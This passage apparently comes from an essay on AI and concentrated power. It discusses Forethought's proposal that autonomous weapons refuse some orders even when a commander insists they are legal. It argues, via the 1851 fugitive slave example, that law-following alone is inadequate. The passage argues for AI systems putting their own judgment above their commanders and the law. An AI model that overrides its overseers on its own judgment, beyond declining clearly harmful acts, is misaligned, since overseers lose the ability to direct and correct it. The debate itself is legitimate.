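A machine that refused to enforce bondage would restore the check that soldiers provide when they will not fire. Forethought wants autonomous weapons to refuse some orders even when a commander insists that they are legal, though it expects people to be reluctant to trust machines with such judgments. It also recommends that AI systems follow the law. That would help against a usurper, but slaveholders seldom had to break the law to keep their slaves, and a machine that followed American law in 1851 would have sent fugitives back to their owners.
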